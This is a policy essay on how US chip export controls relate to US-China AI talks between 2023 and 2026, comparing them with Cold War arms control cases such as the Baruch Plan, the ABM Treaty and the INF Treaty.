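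Sharing the power to punish violations is harder. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. In Scher and colleagues' draft, a council of the United States and China could disable chips remotely if it could not verify that a country was complying. But the council acts by consensus, so a country that cheated could veto its own punishment. The other country would then have to resort to sanctions or sabotage.

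A design without that veto could make every large group of chips stop working unless both governments kept renewing its permission to run. Either government could then punish the other, but Beijing could also shut down American data centres during a crisis over Taiwan. Congress seems very unlikely to accept this.

The companies that could refuse to supply a violator are mostly in the United States, in its allies the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, and in Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its own territory. Chinese officials would have little reason to expect these companies to cut off American buyers if the United States broke the agreement. A neutral supplier would avoid this problem if one existed.

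An agreement may not need a shared punishment if each side can detect cheating early enough. In the small model, a deal can keep both countries from cheating if starting in secret adds less than about nine percentage points to the cheater's chance of winning. Good inspections could keep the gain below that level by exposing a violation while the other side still had time to respond. This would work best if both sides had enough compute to restart quickly, so a very large American lead in chips would make it harder for China to rely on early detection.

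The two governments could develop the inspection tools before agreeing on any limit. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) find in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that verification research may be especially suitable for rivals to do together, compared with other areas that could reveal more secrets or make models more powerful. Joint research would not require Washington to loosen its chip controls first, and Chinese engineers could check each device for backdoors before anyone asked their government to install it.

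## US-China AI talks from 2023 to 2026, set against the controls

No one has yet made an agreement that involves inspections or cutoffs. The United States and China have talked about AI on and off since 2023, and Washington has changed its chip controls repeatedly in that time, which allows a rough test of the claims about the controls. Critics would expect diplomacy to suffer when Washington tightened the controls and to recover when it loosened them, while defenders would expect China to become more willing to talk as the controls held it back.

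| Date | Changes in US controls | AI diplomacy |
|---|---|---|
| October and November 2023 | Washington widens the chip rules to cover the A800 and H800 | Joe Biden and Xi Jinping meet at Woodside, California, and agree to start government talks on AI |
| May 2024 | The 2023 rules stay in force | Officials meet in Geneva |
| November and December 2024 | Washington restricts high-bandwidth memory and adds 140 organisations to its list of restricted buyers | Two weeks earlier, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirm human control over the use of nuclear weapons |
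| January 2025 to April 2026 | Biden issues a global licensing rule, which Trump's officials decline to enforce; they stop H20 sales, allow them again and begin to license the H200 | No official AI talks |
| May 2026 | Washington clears about ten Chinese companies to buy H200s | Trump and Xi meet in Beijing and agree to hold an AI dialogue |
| June to September 2026 | Washington restricts foreign access to Anthropic's newest models, then partly relents | Officials discuss AI in New York; Trump and Xi meet in Washington and agree to set up the incident channel |
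| October and November 2026 | Washington tells civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI, then restricts chips for foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen; Bessent reports an agreement on military AI |

The two governments reached understandings both when Washington had just tightened chip controls and when it was loosening them. Washington tightened the chip rules a month before Woodside and three days before Shenzhen, while the Beijing summit coincided with new licences for the H200. During the long gap between talks, Washington tightened some controls and loosened others, and no talks followed either kind of change. Half a dozen meetings are too few to reveal a pattern, so the details of each meeting matter more than the count.

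### Geneva and the gap that followed

In November 2023, Xi met Biden while in California for a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders (The Washington Times, 2026). At their meeting in Woodside, they agreed that their governments would discuss the risks of advanced AI. China's Commerce Ministry had called the new US chip rules "unilateral bullying" a month earlier, so anger at the controls did not keep Xi from agreeing to talk.

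The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and went badly. MacCarthy and Schonander blame a mismatch between the delegations. The United States sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. The meeting concentrated on military uses of AI but drifted from risks and ways to reduce them towards politics and trade. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese about American restrictions.

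The Geneva talks are the critics' best evidence in the official record, because the controls took up time that the delegates could have spent on safety. Foreign policy officials would probably have raised political grievances under any chip rules, which supports MacCarthy and Schonander's explanation. But a government that sees the controls as the main issue in AI has a reason to send people who can argue about them, so the controls may have helped to cause the mismatch. The Chinese delegates may even have raised the controls because Beijing wanted to bargain, since Singer writes that the United States rejected a "chips for safety" deal that year.

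Although the earlier meeting had gone poorly, Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima on 16 November 2024 that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their own accounts of the Lima meeting. Neither had to concede much, because each already wanted humans to make that decision. When Washington restricted high-bandwidth memory two weeks later, Beijing protested but did not withdraw the statement.

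The two governments held no more official AI talks for two years. The Trump administration allowed H20 sales to China again in July 2025 and began licensing the H200 in January 2026. Talks did not resume in those months, which suggests that the controls were not the main obstacle.

The gap in talks is also a problem for defenders, because the United States held its lead throughout. Washington's attitude probably explains the gap better than either the controls or the lead. The new administration preferred to discuss the opportunities of AI, and if it thought safety talks were unnecessary, it would not have held them even if China was willing.

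### Bessent's lead and Anthropic's Mythos

Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026 ended the gap in AI talks, as Beijing agreed to discuss the subject despite tense relations in the weeks before. According to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026), the United States had sanctioned three Chinese firms over satellite images that helped Iran strike American forces, and several Chinese refineries for buying Iranian oil. Two days before Trump landed, prosecutors unsealed charges against a California mayor for acting as an illegal agent of China. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had also accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies.

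Bessent told CNBC on 14 May that keeping the US lead in AI was "of utmost importance" and that the lead was the reason for Beijing's interest in guardrails, according to *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026). He did not think the two countries would be discussing AI if China were ahead.

MacCarthy and Schonander give a different turning point. On 7 April Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown weaknesses in software, and that it would not release the model to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. The programme grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese. Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

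Mythos alarmed American officials as well. Bessent said the Treasury was working with the 11 largest US banks to patch their software and would move on to smaller ones. He also expected similar leaps from Google's and OpenAI's models. The guardrails he described were meant to stop criminals, terrorists and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models. Such groups could threaten both countries, whichever led in AI.

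The timing favours Mythos as the cause. The US lead had existed for years, so it cannot explain by itself why talks began in May 2026 and not in 2025. The Beijing agreement, however, came five weeks after Anthropic's announcement. Mythos can also explain why the United States wanted to talk, while Bessent's account covers only China's motives, even though Washington's attitude had changed more.

But Mythos was an American model, so it demonstrated both the danger and the American lead. Chinese officials had particular reason to worry about it because it might find holes in their networks and their own experts could not examine it. If a Chinese company had built it first, Beijing might have felt less urgency to talk and Washington more. Bessent may therefore be partly right about why China was interested in May. His counterfactual is weaker, because in the small model shared danger gives both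 countries a reason to make a deal whichever of them leads. China could still have wanted talks if it had been ahead.

Even if the lead helped, a longer lead or tighter chip controls would not necessarily help more. The existing lead, less than a year on most measures, was enough once a model had frightened both governments.

The same interview also gives the critics some support. Bessent said Washington would put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into AI safeguards and then "roll those out to the world". In August, Yuyuantantian complained that the United States wanted its own safety boundaries to become the world's default, which is close to what Bessent had announced. Chinese officials could take this aim directly from the interview rather than infer it from essays about a race.

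The two governments also described the Beijing outcome differently. Bessent spoke of a "protocol" on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state groups. On 19 May Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, confirmed an "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI, a much vaguer term. Fudan University (2026) treated the outcome as part of Xi's wider aim of "strategic stability" between the two countries, and said the summit had helped bring AI into "a more pragmatic framework".

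### New York, Washington and the incident channel

In June the United States extended export controls from chips to AI models. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos that blocks sensitive requests about hacking and biology. On 12 June the government ordered the company to restrict foreign access to both models, and Anthropic withdrew Fable from the public. MacCarthy and Schonander write that by mid-July the government had lifted the order for Fable 5 but still limited Mythos 5 to approved American users. China then agreed to more in September than it had in May.

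Before the September talks, Bessent again mentioned the US lead first, saying "The United States remains the leader in AI" before adding that his government was open to discussing shared risks (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*). He also wanted to keep the two countries' AI systems from splitting apart and expected the talks to cover both open-weight and closed models.

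Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, then met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York on the weekend of 19 and 20 September. Sedensky (2026) reports in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* that the Americans proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. This time Bessent argued that cross-border activity called for more transparency between the two leading AI powers. Xinhua, China's state news agency, headlined its report *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), but Sedensky notes that it gave no specifics.

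China's Commerce Ministry later described this as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trade negotiators led both delegations, so the two sides were better matched than in Geneva. The link to the trade talks, which were already in their eighth round, gives the AI talks a regular venue. It also exposes them to disputes over tariffs and rare earths, which MacCarthy and Schonander had hoped to avoid.

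Trump and Xi endorsed the results in Washington later that week. Both governments published lists of what they had agreed, with nearly the same wording on AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), says the two countries "established" a Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue and would hold the next exchange "by November 2026". *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, records agreement on the "establishment" of an AI Dialogue, with the next exchange "in November 2026", which rules out the earlier date that the American wording allows.

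The White House also announced that both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Chinese list uses "AI" throughout, and AI is the seventh of its eight items.

Both lists include the incident channel, the most concrete product of three years of AI diplomacy. Nobody has publicly shown that it works. Berkowitz pointed out in September that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report and what each government would have to tell the other. On 10 November, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent still described it as a channel the two sides had agreed to establish. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain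 Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Officials could still use such a channel in an emergency, but without an agreed threshold, a government embarrassed by an accident can easily decide that it was too small to report.

It is also unclear whether the November exchange took place. In his 10 November speech, Bessent said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release. Neither Xinhua's accounts of the summit nor the Reuters report of Bessent's interview the next day mentions a session of the dialogue. Officials may have met without announcing it, or the governments may count the presidents' conversation as the exchange.

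### A new chip rule in the week of a summit

In October, during the two months between the Washington and Shenzhen summits, the US government told its civilian agencies to stop using AI from Chinese companies. China's Commerce Ministry expressed "strong dissatisfaction", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

The rule of 16 November went further, because Chinese developers had been training models on American chips in other countries. AsiaOne describes its main parts:

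- Exporters need a US licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees a high risk that someone will divert them to China. American companies that run data centres there are exempt.
- Foreign data centres that supply "significant volumes of computing power" to companies with headquarters in China have 90 days to obtain US licences. Those that carry on without one may face export restrictions themselves.
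- Systems that online retailers and social media companies use do not need the licence, because the department considers them less of a threat to national security.

EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) puts the threshold for some of this access at a total processing performance of 12 million, the measure the chip rules use. About 2,400 A100s would reach it, so the rule is aimed at large customers.

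The new rule also formally ended Biden's global licensing rule, but it still tightened controls in practice, because the Commerce Department had stopped enforcing Biden's rule in early 2025 without replacing it. Billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips had since gone to data centres that Chinese AI companies use.

Washington may have timed the rule to put pressure on Xi. AsiaOne notes that Trump had threatened or imposed technology restrictions before earlier high-level meetings. The Commerce Department may also have needed to look strict at home while Megaspeed, a cloud company, was under scrutiny over possible smuggling.

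Two Chinese ministries responded the next day, but neither threatened to leave the AI dialogue. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that Guo Jiakun of the foreign ministry accused the United States of going against understandings the two sides had reached, and promised "necessary measures". Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry said it would take countermeasures if Washington insisted on going its own way, and that it hoped for a return to consultation.

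Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi asks both sides to address each other's economic concerns and to coordinate more on guarding against AI risks and keeping AI under human control, but he does not mention chips. Five days after the meeting, China took a friendly first practical step in the wake of the rule by extending its suspension of controls on gallium and germanium.

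This is strong evidence against the idea that any new chip control will end AI diplomacy, but weaker evidence about how China will behave once the rule takes effect. Data centres have until about mid-February 2027 to get their licences, so Chinese companies had not yet lost much computing power when the presidents met. Beijing could also hope to change the rule, or how Washington grants licences, at the next Trump-Xi meeting in mid-December, which would fit with its threat being conditional.

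### Who agreed to what on military AI

The main evidence for the Shenzhen agreement on military AI is what Bessent told CNBC on 20 November, and he described the agreement in more than one way. AsiaOne quotes him as saying the presidents agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". He then said both sides agreed that no major military operation should start without a human. A rule for any military decision would cover a single drone choosing a target, but under a rule only for launching major operations, a human could approve an offensive and leave thousands of such choices to machines.

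The Chinese accounts contain neither version. The English one includes Xi's general remark about human control but does not mention military AI. Xinhua's longer Chinese-language account adds that Trump wanted more cooperation on farm products, energy and superintelligence, and that the presidents discussed international and regional issues, but it does not mention military AI either.

Xi may have accepted the principle in a part of the conversation Xinhua left out, or Bessent may have described a general statement about human control as a military one. China had already joined the nuclear statement in Lima, so its officials had little reason to hide such an agreement, and a loose American summary is at least as likely as a Chinese omission. Until Beijing confirms the principle, Shenzhen is weaker evidence than Lima that the two governments can make declarations while the United States tightens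 its controls.

Bessent did not soften his tone either. In the same interview, he said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said people were using in cyberattacks. Bessent, the American official in charge of the AI dialogue, thus presented reaching an agreement with China and staying ahead of it as parts of the same policy. Xi had not made softer language a condition of meeting.

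### Trade, friendship and Taiwan

Trade probably did more than AI to bring the presidents together. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) concludes that Beijing wanted to prolong the trade truce, gain time, and head off new American tariffs and export controls. In September the two sides extended the truce by two months, to 10 January 2027, and confirmed plans to cut tariffs on about $30 billion of goods. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the United States was still trying to get rare-earth shipments back to appropriate levels. Both governments had reasons to keep the relationship calm, and an AI dialogue was an easy way to do so.

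If this is why China agreed, the controls helped, but not in the way Bessent described. China would have been responding to the threat of further controls, regardless of the size of the US lead. Such a threat works only if cooperation brings some reward. China agreed to the dialogue and the incident channel in September, but Washington still tightened the chip rules in November. Chinese officials could conclude that talking about AI does not protect them from new controls, and lose interest in the talks.

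The personal relationship between the presidents also mattered. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that the two hugged on the tarmac and that Trump was the first foreign leader Xi had greeted at the airport since taking power in 2012. Trump told Xi there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge".

Friendship can start talks while officials on both sides are still hostile, but it does little to guarantee that an agreement will last. The Geneva talks did not continue under Biden's successor. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press in September that the emphasis on working-level contacts suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". The two militaries, for example, agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication.

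Taiwan is a more serious threat to the talks than chips. In Shenzhen, Xi warned Trump to avoid major disruptions over the island, and Trump replied that the United States does not support Taiwanese independence, according to Xinhua. Washington has said less about Taiwan publicly. The White House left it out of its official summary of the Beijing summit, although the issue had reportedly been prominent in private, according to The Federal's *White House fact sheet on Trump's China visit highlights trade deals*.

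In 2022 China suspended talks on military affairs and climate change because Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. In 2026 it protested a major chip rule and then received the American president. The comparison is imperfect because relations were warmer in 2026 and China wanted its summit to succeed. Still, Beijing seems to treat the controls as a grievance to negotiate over and not, like Taiwan, as a reason to stop negotiating.

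### Limits that neither government has proposed

Chip controls have not prevented talks, a warning line or declarations. They may have made the results less substantive, but the 2026 record contains no clear case of China rejecting an American proposal on AI risk because of the controls. When Bessent proposed a way to report incidents, China accepted it within a week.

These talks have produced no verified limit on AI development, either under the tight controls of 2024 or the looser ones of early 2026. We can infer little from this about whether the controls would block such a limit, because neither government has publicly offered one to the other. In September, Bessent ruled out a pause, arguing that China would not pause. Trump resisted slowing down because he thought it would help China catch up. Curi and Caputo report that the Chinese foreign ministry responded to the American companies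 that wanted to slow down by warning against "fear-mongering".

Critics can fairly say that race framing helps explain the American refusal, but China's refusal is harder to interpret. Its officials may distrust any limit that American companies suggest, or they may want faster AI development for their own economy and would reject the same limit from a country with no chip controls. An American offer of a specific ceiling, with inspectors in both countries, would start to show which explanation is right, because China would have to say which part it objected to.

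## What Cold War and earlier arms control shows about bargaining from a lead

The United States has offered its rivals many caps on weapons, though neither it nor China has offered the other a cap on AI. In the five cases below, the United States ranged from holding a monopoly to trailing its rival.

| Case | Who led | What leaders said in public | What the US side offered | What the rivals signed |
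|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | The United States and Britain, over Japan | The US secretary of state called for an immediate end to the race in large warships | Smaller fleets for all, and limits on American and British bases near Japan | A 5:5:3 ratio in battleships |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | The United States, the only country with atomic bombs | The US delegate promised to give up the bomb and demanded sure punishment for cheats | International control first, American disarmament afterwards | Nothing |
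| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | The United States in number of weapons, though not by much in atmospheric testing | John F. Kennedy asked Americans to rethink their attitude to the Soviet Union | No American tests in the atmosphere as long as others held off | A ban on tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | The Soviet Union in building missile defences, the United States in the technology behind them | US officials defended their own system as a bargaining chip | Low limits on missile defence | Two defended sites each |
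| NATO's dual-track decision, 1979 | The Soviet Union, in medium-range missiles | NATO announced new missiles and talks together | Fewer or no new missiles in return for Soviet limits | A ban on the whole class, in 1987, after a Soviet walkout |

Of the five cases, only the US nuclear monopoly produced no agreement. In the other four, the weaker side got something in return whenever it accepted a lower limit.

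### Japan's smaller fleet and the American bomb

Charles Evans Hughes, the US secretary of state, opened the Washington naval conference in November 1921 with a detailed plan when the other delegates expected a welcome speech. According to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, he named the ships that countries should stop building and the older ones they should scrap. The encyclopedia 1914-1918-online adds that he wanted a ten-year halt to building such ships and a fixed ratio of 10:10:6 between the American, British and Japanese fleets.

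Japan accepted three-fifths of the American tonnage on the condition that Britain and the United States limit the defences of their bases in the Western Pacific, which would make it hard for either to send a fleet there early in a war. Hughes agreed because he believed, correctly according to The National Interest, that Congress would refuse to pay for major bases in Guam and the Philippines. Japan ended up with the strongest navy in the Western Pacific despite its lower tonnage.

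An AI agreement could follow this pattern if the United States kept more compute and gave up something that mattered more to Beijing than to Washington. But limits in one area shift competition to another. According to a U.S. Navy history, the treaty encouraged countries to turn some battleship hulls into aircraft carriers. A cap on training compute would similarly encourage work on better algorithms. The unequal ratio also did not last, because Japan gave notice in 1934 that it was leaving the treaty.

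In June 1946, when the United States was much stronger than the Soviet Union, Bernard Baruch presented the American plan for atomic control to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. His speech, reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), proposed that an international authority own or manage all dangerous atomic activities, starting with uranium. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the controls were in "effective operation", and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. Baruch had added the penalties himself. According to OSTI's *International Control*, a US government history, the plan he started from left out enforcement to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union.

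Soviet foreign minister Vyacheslav Molotov condemned the plan as a device for keeping the American monopoly, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Ten members of the commission voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then kept the plan from going further.

Joseph Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate at the time, said forty years later that he was certain Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb". If Gromyko was right, Baruch would have failed with any order of concessions, so his failure is weak evidence against asking China to accept controls first and trust the United States to give something up later. The case does show that a monopoly gave Washington no leverage over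 a rival that expected to end it, which the Soviet Union did in 1949.

### Kennedy's speech and the test ban

Critics of race framing have a better example in Kennedy's speech at American University on 10 June 1963. He said both sides had a deep interest in halting the arms race, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the speech. The U.S. and Soviet governments agreed to set up a crisis hotline ten days later, and on 25 July they and Britain agreed on the test ban. The next day the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told an American envoy that the speech was the best statement by any president since Roosevelt.

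However, the two sides had been moving towards a ban for months. American University's *JFK's AU Speech* (2013) recounts that Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy shortly before Christmas 1962 that it was time "to put an end once and for all" to nuclear tests. Kennedy also announced in the speech that high-level talks would soon begin in Moscow, so the speech cannot have brought the Soviets to those talks.

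Kennedy backed the speech with a promise that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Moscow could check whether Washington was keeping the promise, and Washington could withdraw it. Xiao requested similar restraint in asking Washington to hold back new technology restrictions before a dialogue.

Maurer (2018), in *The Forgotten Side of Arms Control*, gives a different reason for the timing. Dwight Eisenhower's administration had sought a test ban partly to stop the Soviets from catching up in test data, which they needed to make warheads small enough for missiles. The treaty came only after the Soviets had caught up in atmospheric testing. It was also narrower than the complete ban Kennedy had announced as his goal, because it still allowed underground tests. The speech probably helped to finish an agreement that both governments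 already wanted and that let both continue their weapons programmes.

### The bargaining chip that Congress disliked

In 1967 Lyndon Johnson proposed that the two superpowers freeze their nuclear forces and give up missile defence. The United States had far more nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union seemed to be ahead in missile defence. Cooper (2025) writes in *The Lost Art of the Bargaining Chip?* that the Soviets refused and suggested cutting nuclear forces to equal levels while leaving missile defence alone. By the early 1980s the Soviets had more weapons and feared American missile defence, and each government had adopted roughly the other's old position. Each objected only to a freeze that would keep it behind, and China has the same reason to dislike a freeze on data centres.

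Richard Nixon's administration proposed its own missile defence system, Safeguard, with twelve sites, in March 1969. That August the Senate split 50–50 on paying for the first of them, and the vice president broke the tie. The next year officials argued that the United States needed Safeguard as something to trade. When American negotiators proposed in April 1970 to limit each country to one or two sites, the Soviets accepted the idea at once.

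Cooper treats Safeguard as part of the pressure that made the ABM Treaty possible. Woolf (2020), in *Bargaining With Nuclear Modernization*, doubts this, because Soviet leaders probably knew that Safeguard had weak support in Congress and may themselves have worried about the cost of missile defence. *Nixon and Arms Control* adds that Moscow had wanted a separate agreement on missile defence for some time, since that would leave it free to modernise its offensive missiles. As Woolf says, nobody can rerun the negotiations without Safeguard. The evidence supports the modest claim that the programme gave the Americans something to give up in a deal the Soviets also had reasons to want.

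The United States nearly came to value its missile defenses too much to bargain them away. In *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), Maurer describes how Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, accepted low limits because they had stopped expecting Congress to fund the full system. They wanted to hold the Soviets to whatever Congress would allow the United States. Then a Senate debate in the summer of 1970 suggested that Congress might fund more sites, and in 1971 the Pentagon demanded four American sites for every Soviet one. The negotiators argued for most of a year before Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger settled for equality because they had concluded that the Soviets would accept nothing else.

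Other bargaining chips became too valuable to trade away. A participant in the arms talks wrote in The Christian Science Monitor's *The bargaining chip theory* (1982) that supporters had described virtually every new strategic weapon of the previous decade as a bargaining chip. The United States deployed all of them except missile defence, which had met unusually strong opposition in Congress. Cruise missiles were one of those chips, and by 1982 the Pentagon planned to buy more than 8,500 long-range ones. In a December 1975 phone call published by the National Security Archive (2014), Kissinger told President Gerald Ford that a new arms agreement, which covered cruise missiles, was "within our grasp" but worried about resistance from the Defense Department. The United States and the Soviet Union did not sign that agreement, SALT II, until 1979.

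At the Reykjavik summit in 1986, Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev came close to agreeing to abolish nuclear weapons, but Reagan refused to limit the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), his planned shield against missiles. The Heritage Foundation's *Why SDI Is No Bargaining Chip* argued that no conceivable Soviet offer could justify giving up or delaying SDI.

The same may be true of chip export controls. The control on the H20 was easy to trade away because a powerful American company wanted it lifted, much as many senators wanted Safeguard ended. But the controls on Nvidia's best chips have strong supporters in both parties, and Congress may soon write some of them into law. An official who calls those controls leverage should be able to name who in Washington would agree to lift them as part of a deal.

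### The walkout of 1983 and the treaty of 1987

Defenders of pressure have most reason to cite NATO's 1979 missile decision, although NATO was not ahead. In 1976 the Soviet Union began to deploy SS-20s, mobile missiles that could hit Western Europe, and NATO had nothing similar there. On 12 December 1979 NATO ministers decided to station almost 600 American missiles in Europe. They also promised a parallel arms control effort "to obviate the need for such deployments" (NATO, *Special Meeting of Foreign and Defence Ministers in Brussels*, 1979). The first missiles would not arrive until 1983, which left nearly four years for talks.

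Formal negotiations began in 1981. When the missiles arrived, the Soviets walked out of these talks and the separate ones on long-range weapons. In January 1985 they agreed to return. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 banned land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres and let inspectors visit the factories. The Soviet Union destroyed about 1,750 missiles and the United States 846.

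Cooper interviewed American officials who had worked on the treaty, and one called the deployments "absolutely essential". Woolf replies that the deployments ended the talks, and that progress came only with Gorbachev, who wanted to reform the Soviet economy and reduce the burden of the arms race. Cooper points out that Moscow agreed to return to the talks before Gorbachev took power in March 1985. This is a good answer about why the talks resumed, but it does not explain the treaty's terms. The Soviets rejected a total ban when Reagan first proposed it in 1981 and moved towards one only in 1986 and 1987, under Gorbachev.

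In 1984, an observer could have blamed the US missiles in Europe for wrecking arms control, and four years later credited them with its success. China's reaction in the first few months after a new chip rule, whether angry or friendly, is therefore poor evidence of the rule's eventual effect. However, the rule's defenders cannot promise that China will have a leader as willing to make concessions as Gorbachev was.

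NATO also said at the outset what kind of agreement would make the missiles unnecessary and gave Moscow a date, which the United States has not done with its chip controls. And NATO was trying to close a gap. Cooper wants the United States to build more nuclear weapons to gain leverage over China and Russia, but he recommends aiming for a rough balance and warns that seeking superiority "would all but rule out any prospect" of agreement. By that standard, his history doesn't support McGuire's plan to extend the AI lead before bargaining.

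### Signing in order to compete

Maurer, in his account of competitive arms control, thinks governments often sign treaties to compete better, by steering a rivalry towards the things they do well. The INF Treaty left out missiles on ships and aircraft, where the United States was stronger. The ABM Treaty held back Soviet deployments while American research continued, and it included a withdrawal clause that Pentagon and White House officials insisted on. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), which appear to be the Nixon administration's talking points, describe the 1972 agreements as "stopping at least part of their programs while we continue our own".

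If Maurer is right, Bessent's habit of praising the American lead while negotiating with Beijing is fairly ordinary. Soviet officials signed arms control agreements without believing that the United States wished them well, and Chinese officials could do the same with an AI agreement. This weakens the critics' claim that agreement depends on a friendlier relationship.

But Maurer's advice is awkward for defenders of a lead too. *Arms Control Among Rivals* (Maurer 2021) advises the United States not to limit technologies in which it has a decisive advantage, to seek equal limits where it can compete but not dominate, and to let rivals lead in weapons it doesn't want. Applied to AI, this would suggest equal limits on models, where the gap is small, and no limits on the number of chips, where the American lead is large. China would want nearly the reverse. And if the American lead in models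 widened, the advice would be to refuse limits on models as well.

Refusing to limit a lead by treaty can also turn out badly for the leader. Around 1970 the United States was ahead in MIRVs, multiple warheads carried on one missile that can hit different targets, and Nixon and Kissinger rejected a ban on them. The Soviets matched the technology about five years later, Cooper says, and their SS-18 missile could carry more of these warheads than American missiles could. Eliminating the SS-18 then became Washington's main arms control goal for two decades, according to Woolf. *Diverting the Arms Race*, a history of the talks, calls the refusal to ban MIRVs a "MIRV mistake". The Soviets might not have agreed to a ban, but the United States would have given up an advantage that lasted only about five years.

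In January 1993, when Russia was too poor to maintain its Soviet-era arsenal, it signed START II and finally agreed to give up its SS-18 missiles. Woolf considers this a clear case of the United States negotiating from strength and getting the terms it wanted. The treaty never took effect. Russia withdrew in 2002, after the United States had left the ABM Treaty, and kept its SS-18s while it developed a successor with ten warheads. Aschenbrenner's late offer to China would risk the same result if China regained enough strength to reconsider.

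### Technology embargoes and shared safety devices

The United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc through a coordinating committee, CoCom, from around 1950 until 1994, so every Cold War treaty in the table was negotiated under an embargo. Export controls evidently can coexist with arms control. The precedent is weaker for a ceiling on compute, because chip controls restrict access to the thing the ceiling would limit, whereas the Soviets built their own missiles.

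The United States gave its rival some technology even during the embargo. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) reports that the United States shared permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. It did not share them with Pakistan because American officials feared that Pakistan would then feel safe enough to keep its weapons closer to launch.

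RAND thinks this worry applies to much AI safety work. For example, a test of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks can also help developers train it to do so. RAND therefore considers it safer to cooperate on incident reporting and risk management, with which China has practical experience, than on technical methods. The incident channel of September 2026 fits that advice, and its closest Cold War parallel is the 1963 hotline.

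### China's suspension of nuclear talks in 2024

China has suspended arms control talks over a separate dispute. In November 2023 China and the United States held their first formal talks on nuclear arms control in almost five years, according to The Spokesman-Review's *China suspends nuclear talks with the U.S. over Taiwan arms sales*. On 17 July 2024 Lin Jian, a foreign ministry spokesman, said China would hold off on another round because the United States kept selling arms to Taiwan. *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang 2024) lists four sales since the November meeting, worth just over $1 billion in total. The US State Department replied that the decision "undermines strategic stability".

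This is linkage, in which progress on one issue depends on concessions on another. American governments have tried it too. Nixon at first wanted to tie arms talks to Soviet conduct elsewhere, but came under pressure to begin them more or less unconditionally, according to Time's *The Detente Dilemma*.

Taiwan may not have been China's only reason for suspending the talks. Kulacki (2024), in *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here's Why*, notes that Lin also referred to other, unnamed American behaviour, and thinks this included limits on Chinese access to critical technologies. The November meeting had also disappointed both delegations, because the Americans learned nothing new about China's nuclear plans and the Chinese saw no sign that Washington would give up "strategic competition". So chip controls may have played some part, but Lin did not mention them, and Kulacki's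 reading is an inference from the general state of relations.

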